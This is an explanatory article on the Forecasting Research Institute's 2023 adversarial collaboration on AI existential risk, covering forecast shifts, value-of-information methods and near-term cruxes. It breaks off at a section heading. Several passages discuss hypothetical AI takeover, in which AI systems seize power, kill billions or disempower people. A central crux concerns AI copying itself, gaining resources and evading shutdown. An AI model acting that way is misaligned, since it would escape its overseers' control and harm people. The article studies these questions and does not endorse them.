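# The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on existential risk from AI

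## Who took part, what they did and how far their forecasts moved

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which builds on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on prediction, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will end human civilization. The eleven people in the concerned group began with a median forecast of a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the eleven in the skeptic group began with a median of 0.10%. For eight weeks they read, argued, made forecasts and looked for the sources of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported final medians of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics.

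In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree do research together, state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would move them. The search for such evidence here focused on cruxes. A crux is a question, usually one that events will settle by 2030, whose answer would change a person's forecast for 2100. For example, whether an AI system will copy itself to escape shutdown by 2030 is a crux for someone who would worry far more after seeing that happen.

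### The tournament of 2022

The project grew out of the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar writes that 169 forecasters worked through four stages of deliberation. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and 89 were experts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts also gave higher estimates for other threats, including nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the gap was much wider on AI. The organizers gave participants incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had not materially changed either group's forecasts.

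Several readers offered explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted that he had been unprepared to argue that people were underrating AI. Damien Laird wrote that comments and chat messages became less frequent as the tournament went on. Other readers blamed the experts, who they thought spent too much time with people who already agreed with them.

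These complaints all imply that better advocates and more time should bring the two sides closer together. The 2023 project was partly a test of this prediction.

### Recruitment and eight weeks of work

FRI picked 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for careful reasoning and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted good communicators who would probably put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Several of these recruits had strong public forecasting records.

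The two groups' ranges did not overlap at the start or at the end, though some opening forecasts were close to the other group's. Three of the concerned participants opened at 10% or lower, one of them at 4%, while two skeptics opened at 1.5% and 3%.

Before the project began, the skeptics received a reading list that included Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of the debate took place in writing, on a private forum where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in when the tone turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then propose cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer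 sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Open Philanthropy.

Participants and staff came up with roughly 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks FRI turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions.

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them hourly for up to ten. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. This was partly because the extra reading and expert sessions were for the skeptics, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The project was therefore a much stronger test of whether the case for concern changes skeptics' forecasts than of whether skeptical arguments change concerned participants'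 forecasts.

Open Philanthropy paid for the project, suggested or approved the concerned experts, recommended the reading and supplied one of the visiting speakers. The skeptics therefore met the case for concern largely as one institution would have presented it, though this doesn't show that anyone distorted the numbers. McCluskey complained that machine-learning expertise was missing, and a critic could similarly object that the choice of experts depended on whom the funder knew.

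### What counted as an existential catastrophe

The most important forecasting question, which FRI called the ultimate question, was "By 2100, will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse would count as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100 and for at least a million years without a break, either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stayed below one million.

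For AI to count as the cause, more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. Half of the panel would come from the global health staff and half from the staff who work on the long-term future. This definition of cause is broad. One skeptic pointed out that it would probably cover a lethal virus that terrorists designed with AI, or a nuclear war that broke out because AI had upset the balance of power. If all humans chose to become digital beings, that would not count.

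The study's definition of existential catastrophe is narrow. It excludes a world in which AI systems take permanent control but humans survive. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised this in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the post that announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2024, and guessed that the definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe to be expected from AI takeover. It would exclude, for example, a scenario Greenblatt described in which AI systems seize power by force and kill billions, while the survivors keep a tiny share of the world's resources and the economy booms.

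Josh Rosenberg, the study's lead author, replied that the team had first wanted something closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They could not turn that into a question with clear criteria for resolving it, and their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough. Rosenberg also cited a check in which the team asked participants how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median skeptic said 1%. The skeptics thought mass death on this scale was several times more likely than extinction or permanent collapse, but the gap between the two groups remained huge.

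That check addresses whether the disagreement came from the possibility that a few people would survive in remote places. It does not cover Greenblatt's peaceful scenarios, in which AI systems gain legal rights, outcompete people and end up owning nearly everything without killing anyone. How far apart the groups would have been on those scenarios is unknown. The choice of definition also affected some of the forecasts.

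### The shifts, and the reasons behind them

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Rosenberg and colleagues published each person's figures and the reasons given.

| Concerned participant | Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% | More weight on an AI takeover that does not cause extinction |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | Public and political attention to AI risk |
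| 6 | 25% | 20% | People took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 7 | 22.9% | 17.5% | Early humans' effect on related species looked less bleak |
| 8 | 21% | 18% | Regulation that now seemed likely |
| 11 | 4% | 2.4% | None |

Three of the six, Participants 2, 6 and 8, pointed to society's response to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, regulators and the public had begun to react, and in May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that put extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Participant 2, who halved a forecast of 60%, cited this change in the public mood. The group's individual reductions add up to 55 percentage points, of which these three account for 38 and Participant 2 alone for 30. Participant 8 is a mixed case because they attributed their change to thinking harder about regulation, which the project itself may have prompted.

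The headline fall in the median, from 25% to 20%, depends on one person's revision. The median of 11 forecasts is the sixth-highest, and Participant 6 gave that forecast both at the start and at the end. Participant 6 attributed the revision to events outside the study.

Participant 1 did credit the discussions, but the revision was hardly a move toward the skeptics. The participant had given more weight to futures in which AI takes over and people do not immediately die out, and tentatively put the chance of such a takeover at 10%, exactly the size of the drop. Participant 1 was no less worried about losing control to AI, but now assigned part of that risk to outcomes outside FRI's definition.

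Among the skeptics five went up, four went down, one stayed put and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, because the two highest forecasters in the group both came down. The reasons were a mixture:

- One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%, the largest rise in percentage points, out of concern about a dangerous period in which AI systems exert growing control over people but are not yet clearly superior to them.
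- Another doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly on realizing that a collapse before 2100 that led to extinction a century later would count, and partly on learning how worried some of AI's own developers were.
- The most worried skeptic first raised one part of the estimate after conversations in the project, and later cut the total from 3% to 2%, expecting regulation to choke off open-source work and slow the technology down.
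- One who had started at 0.000001% noticed an inconsistency. This person saw a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, and almost certainly upward. A forecast that one expects to raise is already too low, so it went up tenfold, and later tenfold again, the second time "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

In that last case, the forecast rose a hundredfold, from one in a hundred million to one in a million, but both probabilities are so low that the group's median did not change.

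The amount of convergence depends on how it is measured. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned median fell. The ratio of the concerned median to the skeptic median fell from 250 to about 167. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that neither group substantially updated toward the other's views. That is a fair summary, although 15 of the 22 participants ended with a different forecast for some reason other than a typing error. Few of them moved much toward the other group.

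Other adversarial collaborations suggest that this is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether scholars who had taken part in such projects thought that they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and had new results to discuss, whereas FRI's participants had only one another's reasoning and the news.

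### Whether the two sides understood each other

In a survey at the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. To check whether the groups had understood each other, they compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view. If the groups had misunderstood each other, their failure to converge would be little evidence of how strong either side's arguments were.

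The concerned group's version of the skeptics' case matched the skeptics' own version well. The skeptics argued that extinction needs many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, that theory without real examples deserves little weight, that nothing shows AI systems will want to harm people on a large scale, that humans will probably solve the control problem, and that 2100 is too soon. The concerned group's version included the many steps required, the difficulty of killing everyone, the reliance on theory, and the human ability to keep dangerous technology in check.

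The skeptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned group distrusts historical base rates for unprecedented events, sees AI progress as very fast, and expects commercial and political incentives to make developers careless. They also knew the two technical arguments, that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) is hard, and that agents with very different final goals will all tend to seek resources and resist interference, a hypothesis called instrumental convergence.

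Alex Lawsen, who took part in the study, remarked in the Forum thread that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments contained nothing like the first item on that group's own list. That item was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission is small, since the published item is based on a quotation from a single participant, but it is telling because the argument mirrors the skeptics' favorite, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. A skeptic could have learned every separate reason for worry and still have missed that the concerned group starts from the opposite default assumption.

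Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. But satisfaction is a poor measure of whether participants were understood, and FRI did not ask during the project whether they felt the other side had grasped their arguments. Some said without being asked that it had not. FRI's own staff also judged how well the summaries matched. A stricter test would have had members of each group try to distinguish summaries written by their opponents from those written by their own side.

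In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call all this "moderate evidence" that limited engagement, weak participants and misunderstanding do not explain the gap. In their conclusion, they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" is more accurate. The hours and the calls show that participants did engage. The survey shows that they could list their opponents' arguments, but Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

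### The sample and the missing comparison group

FRI chose the skeptics because they were skeptical, and people disagree about how much that matters. Lawsen argued in the thread that failing to persuade superforecasters picked for their disagreement is very different evidence from failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. Lawsen added that superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several members of the concerned group had records as good or better.

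David Mathers, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament but not on this project, replied that the two studies should be read together. In his account, neither the fairly ordinary set of superforecasters who heard the arguments under poor conditions in 2022 nor the more skeptical set who heard them under much better conditions in 2023 budged. Mathers thinks the less skeptical superforecasters would most likely have stayed where they were under better conditions too. One of the two domain experts in the skeptic group agreed that the result is somewhat informative, since the skeptics could have started with low forecasts, found holes in their thinking and gone up by a few points.

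Mathers's argument is reasonable, but it relies on combining two groups that worked under different conditions. It also doesn't address a further problem, which another commenter, Arepo, hinted at by asking how FRI had arrived at a concerned group made up of domain experts and a skeptic group made up mostly of superforecasters. Because opinion and background matched almost perfectly, nobody can tell whether the skeptics held firm because they were skeptics or because they were superforecasters. Including a few worried superforecasters and a larger number of unworried AI researchers would have helped to separate the two explanations.

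The study had no comparison group, which is the most serious gap in its design and one that Rosenberg and colleagues do not list among their limitations. FRI could have asked a second set of similar people for forecasts at the beginning of April and the end of May 2023, with no debate in between. Those two months were unusually eventful, and without such a group it is impossible to tell how much of the decline in the concerned group's forecasts would have happened anyway. The reasons people give for changing their minds are only a partial substitute. The missing group also weakens the main negative finding, because debate may have had no effect, or it may have nudged the skeptics' forecasts up while a calming public response nudged them down.

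### A public event that did move its audience

Almost three years later, a much shorter exercise produced a visible shift in views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then led a conversation of about 35 minutes in which he raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

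Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, rose from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median crossed from one range into the next. An hour in a lecture hall raised the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%, slightly more than the concerned group's average fell in eight weeks. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

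The comparison is loose because the Harvard question included the survivable takeovers that FRI left out and was conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and answered minutes after hearing one of the best-known advocates of that view, who is also an author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report a higher number. They report no comparison group and no later poll to show whether the change lasted.

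Among the 15 people in the Harvard audience who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. This fits Alexander's hunch that a first encounter with the arguments can change minds. It may also explain why FRI saw so little movement, since its concerned participants worked on these questions and its skeptics had already been through one tournament about them. Of the ten audience members who called themselves experts, eight gave the same answer before and after the event, and two lowered their estimates.

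## How the study measured what would change a forecaster's mind

Debate alone had changed few minds, so FRI also wanted to know what would. It asked participants to imagine that a particular event had happened by 2030 and to say what their forecast for 2100 would then be. From their responses, it calculated two scores for each such event, or "crux". One measures how much a person expects to learn from finding out whether the event happened, and the other measures how much finding out should narrow or widen the disagreement between two people.

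### Three probabilities and a fourth

Of the roughly 250 ideas for cruxes, 33 became ten-minute "flash" questions. FRI told participants how it would score them, so people could aim for cruxes that would do well. The most promising topics went on to a second round of four questions, at about an hour each:

- whether world output will rise more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070 (the only question with a date after 2030)
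- whether AI will cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first
- whether the US government will adopt at least five of 12 AI policies suggested by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy
- whether safety evaluators will conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown

For each crux a participant gave three probabilities: that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, P(U); that the crux will happen, P(C); and that AI will cause a catastrophe if the crux happens, P(U | C). FRI did not ask for the probability of catastrophe if the crux does not happen, because the other three determine it. Today's forecast has to equal the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. It follows that

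P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

This saved time, but a careless answer to any of the three questions distorts the fourth number. Participants revised P(U) during the project, so the same person may have a different starting P(U) for different cruxes. Readers can check the results using the code and anonymized forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository.

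### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their own forecast. It is low if they think an event is very unlikely, even if it would transform their view, or if the event is likely but wouldn't change their forecast. One skeptic, whom FRI calls Eve, saw a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would play a large part in the worst cyberattacks and some breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve's forecast of catastrophe was 3% with or without those attacks, so the crux had a VOI of zero.

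To measure the size of a change, FRI used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. One common way to score forecasters is by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The divergence is the improvement in that score that a person should expect from replacing an old forecast with a new one, if the new one is right:

D(new, old) = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log[(1 − new) / (1 − old)]

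VOI is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + [1 − P(C)] × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. If it did not, she would lower her forecast to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the divergence is 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of about 0.0045.

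That number means little by itself, so FRI compared it with the highest possible score, which would come from learning the answer to the ultimate question with certainty. For someone whose forecast is 20%, that maximum VOI is 0.217. Alice's crux therefore reaches 2.08% of the maximum, about as much as the median concerned participant expected from some of that group's best questions. On this scale, a crux can move a forecast by eight percentage points and still score only 2%.

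### The limit on a skeptic's expected updates

A forecaster who starts at 0.1% cannot coherently expect their forecast to move far. If they saw a 20% chance that events by 2030 would raise it to 1%, their forecast today would have to be at least 0.2%, twice what it is. They can give at most a 10% chance of reaching 1%, and only if they expect to drop to exactly zero in every other case. The skeptic who began at 0.000001% encountered this limit during the project.

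Under this limit, a skeptic can still change their mind dramatically, but they must think such a change unlikely, which keeps their VOI low on every question. The maximum VOI is about 0.0034 for someone with a forecast of 0.1% and 0.24 for someone at 25%, about 70 times higher. Comparing raw scores would make almost any crux look more important to the concerned group, so FRI also gave each score as a percent of the maximum.

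Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the divergence for the change from 15% to 18% is almost nine times as large. The smaller change scores higher only after one divides each divergence by the maximum for its starting point.

### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two people. It is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer to the crux. A crux is called convergent if its score is positive and divergent if it is negative.

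FRI measured disagreement by adding the divergence in both directions, D(a, b) + D(b, a). This is what the first person would gain by adopting the second's forecast if the second is right, plus what the second would gain by adopting the first's if the first is right. Two people usually also disagree about how likely the crux is, so FRI weighted the two outcomes by a single probability based on the geometric mean of the two people's odds. It multiplied one person's odds by the other's, took the square root and converted the result back into a probability.

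The study's best-known result involves a skeptic called Blake, a concerned participant called Yael, and the question about evaluators and self-copying AI. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 22.17%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Two-way divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
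| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

A yes would increase the disagreement to 0.696, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no is likelier and would reduce it to 0.401. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 0.026 (5.3%) less than now. The maximum VOD equals the whole of the present disagreement, because Yael and Blake would make the same forecast if they knew the outcome.

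Rosenberg and colleagues also express the result in percentage points, but their figures are slightly off. They say the gap should shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 points, a fall of 1.22. A weighted average of 30.3 and 19.2 gives about 21.7, a fall of 1.0. They seem to have taken 5.35% of 22.7, which treats a percentage of the divergence as a percentage of the gap. Their abstract correctly gives the fall as "approximately 1 percentage point".

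The choice of weight matters more. With Yael's 31.5% in place of the blended probability, the expected disagreement is almost the same as today's. With Blake's 15%, it falls by 9.6%. This is because a coherent forecaster cannot expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average. Yael therefore expects no net change in their own forecast and very little in Blake's. Blake thinks a "no" is more likely than Yael does, so Blake expects Yael's forecast to fall. The 5.3% figure is a compromise between the two forecasters' expectations and matches neither.

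Rosenberg and colleagues' alternative ranking combines one group's conditional forecasts with the other group's estimate of how likely each crux is. For the hour-long version of the question about two disasters, the skeptics' median VOI becomes almost 60 times as high when the concerned group's probabilities replace their own. The concerned group therefore expects events to change the skeptics' forecasts far more than the skeptics themselves expect. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people could bet on such differences.

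### Two meanings of "5 to 10%"

FRI took each participant's own best crux and found a median score of 5.29% of maximum value of information (VOI) in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. These figures describe individuals, while similar percentages elsewhere in the study refer to different things. A concerned participant who put the risk at 25% would score about 5.29% with a crux that had a 20% chance of happening and would move their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. A skeptic who put the risk at 1% would score 9.53% with an equally likely crux that moved their estimate to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't.

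The other figure, 5.35%, is the share of Blake and Yael's disagreement that a crux should remove. They are the median pair on this question among the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

At one point Rosenberg and colleagues write that any specific near-term crux could explain about 5 to 10% of the disagreement between the groups, but the analysis they cite for this is about individuals. One person can learn a great deal from a crux without the disagreement shrinking, and the disagreement can grow if the crux moves that person's forecast away from the other person's.

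The individual figures are probably too high as well, because picking each person's best score from more than 30 quick guesses tends to select guesses that were too high by accident. When FRI looked for one question that was informative for a whole group, the best median scores for events by 2030 were 2.43% for the concerned participants and 1.15% for the skeptics.

### How steady the answers were

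FRI checked whether each set of three probabilities was logically possible. If a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the chance of a crux at 20%, and the chance of catastrophe given the crux at 10%, the last two imply at least a 2% chance of catastrophe. P(U | not C), the chance of catastrophe without the crux, would then have to be negative. FRI asked people to revise such answers and dropped six sets that remained incoherent. It dropped seven more in which the implied probability was exactly 0% or 100%, which is possible but hardly believable. These 13 were 2% of the 647 sets it collected. The low number is reassuring about the forecasters' arithmetic but is little evidence of good judgment, because coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

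The 647 sets are also well short of the 814 that 22 people could have given on 37 questions, which makes the group medians harder to interpret. The skeptics' median chance of catastrophe is 0.18% if a leading AI lab is based in a non-democracy by 2030, and 0.21% if none is. Both are higher than their overall median. That could not happen in one person's coherent forecasts, but it can happen with group medians, because each may come from a different person and covers only those who answered.

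Three of the four hour-long questions had nearly identical earlier flash versions, and comparing their results gives a better guide to reliability. The last column below shows the percentage of maximum VOD for the median pair. A minus sign means the crux should move the pair further apart.

| Question | Concerned median, chance of a yes | Skeptic median, chance of a yes | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
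| Two AI disasters, the second larger | 9%, then 5% | 0.2%, then 0.25% | 1.01%, then −0.89% |
| US adopts Muehlhauser's policies | 65%, then 36% | 15%, then 50% | −7.10%, then 0.05% |
| Evaluators find self-copying AI | 40%, then 25% | 1%, then 1% | 5.69%, then 5.35% |

Only the last of the three scores stayed the same. The skeptics' median probability for the policies more than tripled, although the flash version required four of the 12 policies and the longer version required five.

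The concerned group's response to the question about disasters, which FRI called "escalating warning shots", reversed between the ten-minute and hour-long versions. The question described an AI-caused event that kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage within three days, followed within three years by another that kills 100,000 or does $10 billion of damage. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would raise their forecast to 37% after such events, which made them one of the group's most alarming signs. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, below the group's overall forecast, so the group now treated the same disasters as reassuring. The skeptics' forecast moved the other way, from 0.32% to 1.3%.

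Besides allowing more time, the longer version included clarifications from FRI, for example that drone attacks in Ukraine would not count but a terrorist's AI-designed bioweapon would. The concerned participants also disagreed widely. After such disasters, one would have put the chance of extinction at 90% and another at 6%. With answers that far apart among 11 people, one or two changes of mind can swing the median, so it is hard to tell from these answers whether the concerned group would find such disasters alarming.

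### What people had in mind when they answered

FRI asked participants how likely an AI-caused catastrophe would be "conditional on this question resolving positively", meaning if the crux happened. Participants could read this causally, by imagining the event added to a world that was otherwise unchanged, or evidentially, by also considering what else must be true in a world where it had happened. For example, strict regulation might make AI safer, but news that governments had passed it might suggest that AI had become frightening enough to force them to act.

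Rosenberg and colleagues believe, based on the written explanations, that most participants used the evidential reading. That is the right reading for a study of what would change people's minds, since people in 2030 will be reacting to the news and to everything it implies. But it means a government can't use the scores to judge whether a policy would reduce the risk. If some participants used the causal reading, part of the apparent disagreement comes from participants interpreting the question differently.

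The two groups may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. Alex Lawsen pointed out that a worried person who reads "Will an AI resist being shut down?" may think of a system that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic thinks of a laboratory result that meets the criteria only on a technicality. They would seem to disagree about what the event implies, even if their reactions to either event would match. Wesley, a concerned participant, had this problem with a question on whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of AI systems pursuing instrumental goals such as self-preservation. Wesley wrote that the forecast was "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who was judging.

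More precise wording would help, but probably only up to a point. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a different way to compare views, in which a person puts their own probabilities into someone else's model of how events lead to an outcome and calculates the result. This would show whether two people disagree about the probabilities or about the steps in the model.

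### One crux at a time

FRI asked about each crux separately, but in 2030 people will learn most of the answers at once. The scores cannot be added up because the cruxes overlap. For example, if AI systems write and release better AI systems on their own, evaluators are also more likely to find dangerous abilities. Low scores for individual cruxes also do not show that the answers would be uninformative together, since several surprises in the same direction might change a forecast far more than any one of them. The finding that near-term events explain little of the disagreement therefore applies only to events considered individually.

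The ranking of the cruxes is uncertain too. Rosenberg and colleagues used a bootstrap test to see how much of it was due to chance. They repeatedly drew groups of 11 from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the median VOI each time. In the concerned group, the question about world output ranked above almost every other question in all the samples, and a few others near the top were fairly stable, but the order below them was much less certain. Among the skeptics, the leading question ranked above each rival in only about 75% of samples, and the order of the lower-ranked questions was mostly due to chance. For example, the sixth-ranked question, on US policies, ranked above the seventh only about half the time.

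Even this test is lenient, because it shows what might have happened with a different mix of the same people but treats each person's answers as fixed. The questions that FRI asked twice suggest that those answers were unsteady.

### Do people change their minds as they predict?

A conditional forecast is partly a prediction of how the forecaster's own views will change, and the project produced some early evidence of how accurate such predictions are. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference. Their median forecast was 20% if the US adopted at least four of Muehlhauser's ideas by 2030, and 22.9% if it did not. Yet during the same two months, three of them lowered their forecasts because of how society was responding to AI, one of them by half. Rosenberg and colleagues say these facts seem inconsistent. They may be consistent, since a change in the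 public mood could matter more than any list of policies, but the example gives little reason to trust people's predictions of how they will change their minds.

FRI's later work did more to improve the questions than to test the answers. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their view of AI risk. They turned the results into 75 questions, and eight highly skilled forecasters gave conditional forecasts on them. The new questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The best of all the new questions, about large-scale deaths from AI and an ineffectual response, reached 6.34% of the maximum value of information (VOI), while the best of the popular ones reached 0.28%.

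These scores have the same weakness as those of 2023, because they rely on what people say would change their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues include conditional forecasts among the "unusually difficult" tasks in their study, along with very low probabilities and distant dates. In August 2024 FRI opened the ultimate question and four of the most informative indicators to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting website Metaculus. The series includes conditional pairs, which ask for one forecast if an event happens and another if it does not, so forecasters don't have to derive the second from the first. McCaslin and colleagues propose that researchers check whether forecasters change their views as they said they would, as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

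## Which events by 2030 would change minds, and how they are turning out

No single event by 2030 would resolve much of the disagreement between the two groups, but the rankings show which events mattered most to each. The table lists such events and gives each group's median probability that the event happens, along with its median forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it does not. Rosenberg and colleagues took each median separately, so the figures in the same row may come from different people.

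| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: if yes, if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6%, 32.4% | 3% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40%, 18.9% | 2% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25%, 22.8% | 1% | 1.0%, 0.10% |
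| A solution to alignment that works in theory | 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 5% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28%, 16.7% | 5% | 1.0%, 0.02% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction | 40% | 25%, 25% | 20% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own | 2% | 20%, 20.9% | 0.3% | 1.0%, 0.10% |
| Developers shut down an AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30%, 17.8% | 5% | 0.20%, 0.12% |

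### Self-copying AI, the best convergent crux

ARC Evals, now called METR, assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. The study's best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar organization will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild".

This was the top convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, 33 of them on the hour-long version of the question and 16 on the ten-minute version. Rosenberg and colleagues give the runner-up as the question on AI that writes and releases better AI, with seven pairs. But the question about two AI disasters came first for 11 pairs if its two versions are also combined. The remaining pairs were spread across 18 other topics.

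Finding these dangerous abilities in AI by 2030 would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but the median skeptic sees only a 1% chance of that happening. Most of the expected narrowing between the two groups therefore comes from the case where the abilities are not found. The median concerned participant's forecast would then drop from 25% to 22.8%, because AI would have advanced for years without the abilities coming to light.

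That relief would be justified only if evaluators had tested thoroughly for these abilities. Ume, a concerned participant, doubted that anyone would think it a good idea to test them in a sufficiently open environment. The question could therefore resolve negatively for lack of adequate tests, even if AI systems had the abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that nearly all participants agreed a yes would be bad news, but the concerned group's comments were more mixed. Xander would add ten percentage points because dangerous AI would seem closer. Zoe would be slightly less worried because evaluators would have shown they could detect the problem. Riley could not say how these two effects would balance. The group's median forecast after a yes is 25%, the same as its initial median.

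The wording is also ambiguous. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post about the study, one reader asked what evading deactivation means. It could mean only that a system can keep spare copies running with several cloud providers, or it could mean the harder task of getting into secured private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers.

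The study's resolution rules only partly settle this. They require real-world conditions or a close simulation, let each evaluator set its own standard of effectiveness, and send disagreements between evaluators to a panel, but they don't specify which reading is right.

Some skeptics had the same worry. Ash could imagine the question resolving yes "in an underwhelming way", and Eve thought safety organizations had "powerful incentives" to conclude that the conditions had technically been met. Blake would have given a "far, far lower" probability to a model doing these things unprompted in the real world, which may explain why a yes would barely change Blake's forecast for 2100.

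### Changes of mind among trusted people

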